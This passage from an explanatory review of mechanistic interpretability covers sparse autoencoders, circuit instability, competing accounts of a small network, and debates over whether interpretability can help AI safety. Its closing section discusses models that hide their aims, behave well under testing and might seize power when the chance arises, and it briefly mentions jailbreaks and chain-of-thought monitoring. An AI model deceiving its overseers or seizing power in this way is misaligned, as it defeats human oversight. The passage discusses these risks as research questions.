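Researchers already knew that a broad feature in a small SAE can split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a feature for base64 text had split into three, one of which responded to digits. If splitting were the only difference, a larger SAE would be a more detailed version of a smaller one. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a feature improved the small SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the feature supplied information the small SAE had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature repeated information the small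 SAE already had.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these 657 features to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so the smallest SAE had been incomplete.

The larger SAEs also merged features, because their training rewards them for using few features at a time. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn one feature for each colour and each shape, and it needs two of these six features to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn one feature for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only one to describe the same square. The second description is sparser, but "blue square" is not a more basic concept than "blue" or "square".

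Leask and colleagues looked for merged features by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so the decomposition was far from exact.

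Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features. They are unsure whether such a list exists.

### Circuits that change with the data and settings

To find a circuit, a researcher has to estimate how much each connection in the network matters. Patching every connection separately takes too many runs in a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effects from the gradient, which gives the response of the model's output to a very small change in an activation:

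estimated effect = gradient × difference between the two activations

The researcher averages these estimates over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the resulting circuits are, taking up the statistical approach of the dead-salmon paper. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, making a verb agree with its noun, and completing a year with a later one. For each task, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then ran a refined version of EAP on each dataset and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index:

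J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

An index of 1 means that two circuits are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The average was 0.561, at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The circuits also disagreed with the full model's answer on 44% of inputs. When the researchers generated new datasets or reworded the prompts instead, the average index was about 0.79 to 0.80. They did not reword the verb prompts, so the average for reworded prompts covers only two tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 when researchers redraw the data.

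Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect still varied between prompts by about half its average size. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) varied even more, often by more than their average for a given connection.

Changing the settings had an even larger effect. For the year task, two versions of the method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a Llama model. The circuits were about equally accurate, as their predictions differed from the model's on 20% and 19% of inputs. Yet they shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086).

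That pair is better evidence of non-identifiability than most of the study's other comparisons. On the name and verb tasks, the circuits found in the same Llama model gave different outputs from the full model on about 70% to 80% of inputs, and differences between failed explanations do not show that several good ones exist. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability does not prove non-identifiability, because the circuits might converge with more data or more exact estimates. Unidentifiable explanations would still fit equally well however much data researchers collected.

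### Three accounts of how a network combines shuffles

Three teams have given different accounts of the same kind of small network trained on mathematical tasks, even though such networks should be easier to explain because researchers understand the task completely and can test every input.

The task is to combine two shuffles of, say, five cards. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always gives the same result as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call such a collection, with its rule for combining members, a group. The network has one hidden layer. It receives two shuffles *a* and *b* as arbitrary labels and must output the label of the combined shuffle *ab*.

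Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign each shuffle *x* a matrix ρ(x) so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer *c* by tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c* and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

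For the right answer, c⁻¹ exactly undoes *ab*. The product is then the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible score.

The evidence looked strong. With two kinds of matrix, the formula accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only that part of the scores improved the network's predictions. The input weights lay almost entirely in the directions expected from the matrices. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the entries of ρ(ab) from the hidden neurons. When they deleted the corresponding directions for the more important kind of matrix, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Deleting the parts they considered noise did no harm. They obtained similar measurements for seven groups and two network designs.

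In most of the neurons, ρ(ab) explained only 11.3% of the variation, slightly less than the 12.1% that the account left unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the unexplained part was a by-product of the way the network multiplies.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the signal entering a neuron from each shuffle took only a few distinct values. In their example, a neuron checks whether the card from place 5 ends up in place 1. Suppose the shuffle performed first moves that card to place *k*, and the other shuffle moves whatever is in place *j* to place 1. The card reaches place 1 only if k = j. The two shuffles contribute 2k − 6 and 6 − 2j to the neuron's input, so the total is

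2k − 6 + 6 − 2j = 2(k − j)

This is zero exactly when the card ends up in place 1. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of places, and together their answers identify any shuffle. The 24 shuffles with a yes answer to a given question are called a coset.

A network that uses cosets would also produce most of the earlier evidence for matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues proved that if a network scores each answer by how many cosets the answer shares with *ab*, the scores correlate with the matrix formula. Neurons that sort shuffles into cosets also lie in the directions that the matrices predict, so deleting those directions removes the coset information. The original ablations had shown that the directions mattered, but not that the network used them to multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues found no sign of the lookup tables or the multiplication, except in the simplest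 case, where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

Stander and colleagues then tested predictions on which the accounts differed. If a neuron's input matters only because zero signals a match, the sign of the input for a mismatch should make no difference. The networks normally turn negative inputs into zero. When the researchers made them use the absolute value instead, average accuracy over 128 networks rose from 99.99% to 100%, and the loss fell. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this. Reversing the sign of both shuffles' contributions also did no harm, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. In the paper, the researchers thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

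A third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), found structure that both earlier teams had missed. Their paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reports that the network learns a small set of vectors, which the matrices move onto one another. For five cards, the main example is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The matrix for a shuffle rearranges these vectors just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. A neuron's input from one shuffle depends on which of the five positions a vector moves to, so that input can take only five values. This accounts for both the distinct values that Stander and colleagues saw and the matrix directions that Chughtai and colleagues found throughout the network.

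Wu and colleagues also tested explanations in a new way, by writing a program that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation produces a low minimum. Trying all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, so a good explanation should give a minimum close to the true accuracy in less time.

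Wu and colleagues' account gave a guarantee of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks trained on five cards, but the calculation ran three times faster than trying every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. This is good evidence that the new account is more complete, although they had to translate the earlier accounts into programs themselves, and another translation might give better guarantees. They describe their account as a step towards unifying the earlier two.

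### When an explanation need not be unique

Some researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example in their exclusive-or study, and accept that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as one practical way to divide up the activations. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

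The reply works for claims about correlation and about the effect of a particular intervention. If a feature reliably detects Supreme Court citations, it does so whether or not another seed would have produced it. Similarly, patching one connection on one prompt has a definite result, regardless of how many other circuits exist. But the reply does not support the stronger claim that a circuit contains *the* parts responsible for a behaviour.

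The reply also works for claims of usefulness, because an explanation doesn't have to be unique to do well on its intended task. The exception is a task that needs a complete list of features, such as ruling out that a model will ever lie. Two explanations that agree on the tested inputs may also imply different results when someone changes the network. If only one of two circuits includes a neuron, they suggest different answers about whether an engineer can safely remove that neuron.

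The reply fails for claims about the algorithm. If a neuron computes "not both" in one reading and "neither" in another, at most one of these can be its only role in the calculation, and the usefulness of either reading does not show which is correct. Until a new test distinguishes between the explanations, researchers can claim only what they have in common. In all three accounts of the shuffling network, for example, the network uses the structure of the group instead of memorising 14,400 separate answers.

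## Sparse autoencoders and the comparison with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the main tool of mechanistic interpretability because of striking examples, before researchers showed that SAE features depend on the random seed and that SAEs get good labelling scores even on networks with random weights. Few researchers had checked whether SAEs do any practical job better than simpler methods. When several teams compared them in 2025, the simpler methods usually performed better.

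### The training objective

An SAE's encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, with one number for each feature. Its decoder then uses z to build an approximation of x, called x̂:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and the columns of W₂ are the features' directions. The function σ sets small values to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

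loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second adds λ for every feature the SAE uses. Suppose an SAE can describe some activations with three features and an error of 0.20, or with five features and an error of 0.05. At λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.50 and 0.55, so training favours the sparser description. At λ = 0.05 they are 0.35 and 0.30, so training favours the more accurate one. The SAE could learn to copy its input if λ were zero, which would explain nothing, and it would switch every feature off if λ were very high.

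Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be one that people can understand, but nothing in the training formula measures this. Some SAEs penalise the total strength of the features instead of their number. That penalty is the same for one feature with a strength of 3 as for three features with the same direction and a strength of 1 each, so it does not favour representing a concept with one feature over splitting it among several.

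Counting the active features has a different weakness, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in March 2025. The count limits only how often features are active on average, so an SAE can have some features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, as long as the others fire rarely. These frequently active features often have no clear meaning.

The usual labelling scores can hide this problem because they weight every feature equally. An SAE could copy the activations using only 1,000 meaningless features and still get an excellent average score if its other 99,000 features each responded to a particular pair of words. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that fire often.

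Researchers nevertheless judged new SAE designs mainly by the two quantities in the formula, reconstruction error and sparsity. For example, Anthropic confirmed that two newer types of SAE reconstruct activations clearly better than an older type at the same sparsity. The newer types were therefore better at the training task, but this result didn't show that they helped anyone understand a model.

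### From a one-layer model to Claude

Two papers from Anthropic made SAEs popular. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) trained SAEs on a small one-layer transformer and found features that, unlike most single neurons, each seemed to respond to one thing.

In May 2024 they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot, and reported features that responded to the same concept in different languages and in images. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activation, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers. Another had a label about advanced AI systems causing unintended harm or becoming uncontrollable.

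Many people inferred that the method would scale to the largest models and give researchers a list of a model's concepts and a way to control them. Chris Olah of Anthropic told the New York Times that the problem that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock, but that many other challenges remained.

The Claude work showed that SAEs can find features with recognisable meanings in a large model, and that changing some of them changes what the model writes. But a prompt can also make a chatbot talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the paper did not compare its features with prompting or with other ways of changing a model's behaviour.

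### Casper's ten predictions

In *EIS XIII*, an essay from a series on interpretability as engineering, Casper (2024) scored the Claude paper against ten predictions he had published before it came out. The Manifold prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the predictions with his probabilities.

| What the paper might contain | Probability | Result |
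|---|---|---|
| People judging whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Hand-picked features turned up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| A model that loses unforeseen harmful abilities when an SAE is active | 20% | No |
| A harmful behaviour found and fixed, where the SAE's training data contained it | 25% | No |
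| A new flaw found and fixed, where the training data did not contain it | 5% | No |
| Unusual inputs detected by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Edits that nobody had chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper had given each possible result a probability *p*. The paper gained 1 − *p* points for each result it achieved and lost *p* points for each one it didn't. The three successes added 0.26 points and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. The expected total is zero if the probabilities are right, so Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations.

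The score is weak evidence of that. Casper's probabilities implied that, on average, one of the seven unlikely events would happen, and none did. If the events were independent, the chance of none happening was about one in three. The pattern in the table matters more. Earlier papers had already done everything in the first three rows, and most of the other rows would have required the SAE to compete with another method or deal with a problem its developers had not picked.

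Some readers replied that learning whether SAEs work on large models was important, and that outside researchers could not have run that experiment. Another suggested that steering Claude was already a practical task. Casper answered that researchers should choose the edits in advance and compare SAEs with established editing methods. He acknowledged that the high initial cost of training an SAE makes a fair comparison difficult.

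The market was on whether anyone would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. The person who ran it had presumed the answer was no and invited objections, so the resolution did not rest on a thorough search of the literature.

### AxBench: finding and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the missing comparison between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and simpler methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. It used two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. The concepts, 500 for each of four layers, came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written labels for SAE features. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it.

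In the detection task, each method had to separate new passages that expressed the concept from passages that did not. Some of the latter were deliberately difficult and used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the model had to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was

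score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and an answer with a zero on any of the three scored zero overall. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give an example from their own use of the benchmark. They asked Gemma how to say "good evening" in French while turning up a feature for alcohol. Gemma answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

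One of the simplest competitors was the difference in means:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations steers the model, and measuring how far an activation extends along the direction detects the concept. The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUROC (0.5 is chance level), and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

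| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

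SAEs did poorly even though every concept came from a list of SAE labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary often contained a suitable feature that the label did not point to, which fits Huang and colleagues' findings from their audit of neuron labels. But a program that only counted words did about as well as the feature chosen this way.

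Choosing better features for detection did not improve steering. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but were worse than SAEs at steering. The difference in means beat the SAE in only 58.7% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, while prompting beat it in 94.5%.

Several of the AxBench researchers had a stake in rival methods, since they had worked on distributed alignment search and introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper. That can't explain why prompting did so well, because prompting also beat ReFT-r1. The researchers also conceded that poor labels were at least partly responsible for the SAEs' low scores. AxBench tested SAEs as people were using them, with the labels then available, so its scores do not show how well the same features could do with better labels.

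### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing, a task that seemed to suit them. A probe usually combines all the numbers in a layer's activation, many of which are irrelevant to what it is meant to detect. If SAE features correspond to the model's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data.

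The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the activations directly. They tested all the methods with little training data, with very unequal numbers of the two answers, with deliberately wrong labels, and on text that differed from the training text.

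With so many methods and settings, some SAE would look best on some dataset by luck. To avoid this, the researchers imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on one set of data and then uses it on another. They asked whether this person would do better with SAE probes among the options. (For the tests with wrong labels and changed text, where such a choice would be unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe.)

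Under normal conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage in the harder conditions either. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but it did not respond to the French phrase and scored only 0.64 on the text translated into French.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in a passage instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token. They then improved the ordinary probes by letting them combine information from the whole passage, and SAE probes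 won only 8.7% of the time. Much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes that used the whole passage with ordinary probes that used only the last token.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the work, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked for a strong competing method. This discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to perform better.

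They also tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on the probing tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity had not clearly made SAEs more useful for finding concepts. They acknowledge that probing is only a stand-in for usefulness, and that even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might not help a probe much.

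### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as recognising deception, they should already improve some easier task or make it possible. As the easier task, they chose detecting users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others and on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

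An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.99 even on new kinds of prompt. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of prompt, where the researchers had expected SAEs to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

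To test whether the SAE was losing information, they trained a linear probe on its reconstruction of the activations. This probe did almost as well as one trained on the original activations when the test prompts resembled the training prompts (a difference of 0.0018), but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded some information relevant to harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues were unsure how much of the poor result was due to the SAEs. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could do badly. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because an SAE had helped the team clean the data. It had a feature for question marks that separated harmful from harmless prompts, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues, which the linear probe might otherwise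 have learned.

The team stopped prioritising research on improving SAEs. They cited their own results, along with AxBench, the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model with SAEs, which worked no better than simpler methods. No single failure was decisive, but they thought successes should have been easier to find if SAEs were a major advance. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they did not call SAEs useless and still encouraged work on the method's known faults.

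These results are not completely independent. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan contributed to both the DeepMind work and the probing study, so a shared view about what makes a good test could have affected both. But they had also helped to build Gemma Scope, so they had more reason than most to hope that SAEs would succeed. AxBench, from a Stanford team, reached a similar conclusion on different tasks.

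### Concepts nobody thought to look for

All these comparisons tested concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance. A probe or a difference in means needs examples of the concept, whereas an SAE produces its dictionary without them. Defenders of SAEs therefore see their main use as exploration, meaning discovering things about a model or dataset without knowing beforehand what to look for.

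Smith and colleagues, for example, had not been looking for the question-mark feature, and were not sure they would have noticed the problem without it, except by reading through the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of those labels turned out to be doubtful. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label a quarter of the time.

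Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary linear probe, trained on the faulty labels, picked out many of the same doubtful sentences. They also used a linear probe to find an accidental clue in a dataset of human and machine-written text, where the machine-written passages more often ended with a full stop. They found it by running the probe over a large body of other text and looking at what it responded to most. However, the SAE's grammar feature was considerably more accurate than the linear probe on the sentences that the language models had flagged as mislabelled.

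When a simple method later reproduces a discovery made with an SAE, the SAE still came first, but the claim that the discovery needed an SAE is weaker. The same thing happened to an experiment that used SAE features to remove unwanted information about gender from a classifier of people's professions. Casper had praised the experiment as a useful proof of concept, but simply deleting gendered words later proved effective too.

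An SAE can reveal unexpected concepts, but if a concept is missing from its dictionary, a researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE failed to find it. The dictionary has a fixed size, and training with another random seed may produce different features.

### A reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen retested SAEs on steering. They labelled features with the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, instead of using Neuronpedia's labels. If a feature was often active in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others, "baseball" became a candidate label.

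They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that scored poorly on a measure of their effect on the model's output. For each of 11 Stack Exchange sites, they kept the 50 best remaining matches between a feature and a tag. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these features and scored the answers with AxBench's method. On several sites, the features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on this model and SAE features chosen by their labels scored less than 0.2.

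Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to AxBench's, so the improvement came mainly from the choice of features and labels. The features they chose also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain came from choosing features that are good for steering. They developed the procedure on one layer and seven of the sites, but it also worked on a layer they had not used for tuning.

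The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the researchers tested their method on their own concepts but took LoRA's score from AxBench, whose concepts were often harder and described particular tokens. Their own concepts were tags such as "baseball", which are easier targets. Prompting scored higher on these tags than it had in AxBench, and LoRA might have too.

AxBench had also started from a sample of concepts and tested whether a method could steer towards each one, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best of a huge number of possible pairs. Their result shows that some features steer well, but there may be no such feature for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

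They also attribute the difference partly to steering strength, but this explanation does not hold up. They say that AxBench used the same strength for every feature, while they chose it separately for each one. But Wu and colleagues say in AxBench that they also chose the strength separately for every concept.

Prompting still beat the SAEs, and an attempt to repeat the result on a Llama model failed. The claim in the paper's full title, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", is therefore stronger than its evidence. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a label is correct. Their result is useful for that purpose because it shows that AxBench's low scores reflected bad labels as well as bad features, as Wu and colleagues had suspected. But the new labels depend on a large collection of tagged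 posts, so for this use SAEs lose much of their advantage over methods that need examples.

### Why the field converged, and then turned away

In 2026, Christopher Potts, one of the Stanford researchers behind AxBench, recalled that from late May 2024 to late March 2025 people treated "mechanistic interpretability" and "SAEs" as the same thing. He said junior researchers he met could not imagine another approach. He had warned in August 2024 that this consensus was premature, because SAEs had no record of successes that would justify neglecting the alternatives.

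Potts thinks the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration persuaded the field. He also points to the culture of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the SAE work appeared. Its members value reasoning from first principles, and an elegant mathematical argument can have a lot of influence there before much evidence exists. He accepts that a conclusive argument might have justified so much work on SAEs. But an SAE has to trade accuracy for sparsity, and there is usually no single best dictionary, so he thinks researchers should have spread their effort over several methods.

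Potts thinks negative evaluations made little difference until influential people within the SAE movement began to criticise it. He connects this with the lack of shared benchmarks. Olah and Adam Jermyn had argued that a young field needs freedom to explore without fixed measures of success. Potts has some sympathy with that argument, but thinks that without benchmarks, famous groups get attention whatever they do, while others struggle to be heard. His team built AxBench in a few months with little money, and he thinks a rich company could make such tests regularly and still explore freely.

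The DeepMind decision supports only part of Potts's account. It came from insiders and had a large effect, as he says, but the team cited AxBench among its reasons, so outside criticism had reached them within about two months. Potts also has a preferred alternative, since he works on causal methods such as distributed alignment search. His explanation of other people's motives is an informed but untested opinion.

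He considers the reversal as irrational as the boom, and compares it to learning that a jigsaw is good only for cutting curves and deciding that carpentry is useless. Some people he knows became more sceptical of interpretability as a whole, especially after DeepMind later moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The published results do not justify this broader scepticism, because many of the comparisons were between interpretability methods. The probes and differences in means that beat SAEs also work on a model's activations.

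Researchers were still studying SAEs in 2026, testing them against random baselines (Korznikov and colleagues) and looking for better ways to label their features. The evidence supports using an existing SAE to explore a model or dataset, then checking the finding with a simpler method. It gives much less support for training an expensive new SAE to detect a known concept or steer a model towards it. Potts estimates that the computing needed to retrain the Gemma Scope collection would cost more than $200,000.

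Anthropic and others have turned to related methods. A transcoder learns to predict the output of part of a network from its input, using a few features at a time, so it approximates a step in the computation instead of a single set of activations. A crosscoder extends the idea to several layers. Smith and colleagues also doubted that these methods would transform the field, but AxBench and the probing study did not test them. Both methods still assume that a sparse approximation can stand in for the network, and their features need labels.

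## Disputes over what interpretability has delivered for AI safety

Many people study the insides of AI models because they hope to catch one that is deceiving its developers. A model with hidden aims might behave well in every test and act on those aims only when nobody was checking, but researchers might still find evidence of them in its internal computations.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes interpretability will provide an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, its weaknesses against jailbreaks, and much else. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, then scan it again. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely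 on it.

Amodei would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the scan might come too late. He therefore urges other companies to invest more. He doesn't want governments to mandate such scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require.

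Most of Amodei's evidence concerns scientific progress. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may have a billion concepts or more, so these would be about 3% of the total at best. Anthropic's researchers had also traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, by going from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Amodei admits a gap remains between findings like these and practical value.

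### Lenient standards and toy problems

Two years earlier, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ségerie (2023) had disputed nearly every reason people gave for expecting interpretability to make AI safer. One of his complaints, which Casper had also made, was that people judge interpretability more leniently than other methods. Researchers had recently found strings of text that broke the safeguards of leading chatbots, without interpreting the models' internals. Ségerie thinks AI safety researchers would have been thrilled if interpretability had produced the same result.

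The engineering critique behind this complaint makes four objections to mechanistic work in AI safety:

- Papers build their case on hand-picked examples. The published pictures of what neurons detect are much clearer than a random sample, and researchers rarely correct for having looked at many neurons.
- Researchers study toy tasks without explaining why they chose them, so they may have tried several and reported the one that worked. These tasks also have simple solutions that a person can guess, whereas people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program.
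- The work doesn't scale, because experts have to think up each hypothesis about a mechanism by hand.
- It has not given engineers tools that compete with the alternatives. Finding a part of a network that performs a task is not impressive in itself, since researchers can get a network to perform a task just by deleting the weights that don't help.

The critique concedes to the field's defenders that exploratory work is worthwhile, and it praises the curve-detector and name-completion studies for their careful tests. One reader objected that hypotheses need not be generated fully automatically, as long as the human labour grows much more slowly than the network. The objection about scale has weakened since 2023, because researchers have applied their tools to commercial models. The objection about usefulness has held up better, as the comparisons between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and simple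 probes showed.

### Can anyone find deception by looking?

Ségerie mainly criticises the plan to search a model for deception. One version, enumerative safety, would list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. SAE features depend on the random seed, which already makes a complete list doubtful, but Ségerie argues that even a complete list wouldn't show whether the model is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, combine many harmless parts. Situational awareness, for example, includes knowing the date and what the user needs, and a model without that knowledge would be less useful.

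There may also be no deceptive thought to find. Ségerie quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a factory cleaning robot has no reason to plan for being in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan to do so, and still take the opportunity when it comes. Hubinger had ranked eight levels of interpretability technology, of which only the top two would help against deception. Ségerie thought the field had reached the second-lowest level.

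He expected that if a company ever discovered deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would probably have contributed more than interpretability. He preferred to prevent deception, and suggested that developers could keep models reasoning in plain English so that people can monitor the chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers.

The longest argument in the comments was about basic science. One reader replied that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical uses, and that interpretability is the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. Ségerie answered that this argument would justify any research at all. Another reader compared the problem to mass-producing superconductors, arguing that understanding how they work may be hard, doesn't guarantee a design that factories can make, and isn't the only way to find one.

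A third reader cited the discovery that a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello develops an internal representation of the board, and that changing this representation changes the moves it predicts. Most theories of deep learning give no reason to expect this. The result is good evidence that interpretability can teach researchers something about neural networks, but it has little bearing on whether they could catch a deceptive one. Even the reader who brought up Galileo agreed that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on interpretability. Ségerie counted 14 interpretability projects among the 16 at one training programme in June 2023.

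Ségerie also thinks interpretability could do harm, by giving developers a false sense of control or by helping them build more powerful models. He gives the example of induction heads, attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text, whose discovery led to better model designs. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists the same discovery among the field's successes. Both can be right about the discovery's effect, since they disagree about whether faster progress in AI is good.

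### The argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the difficulty lies in the models themselves, which are complex systems. Scientists study such systems through their large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

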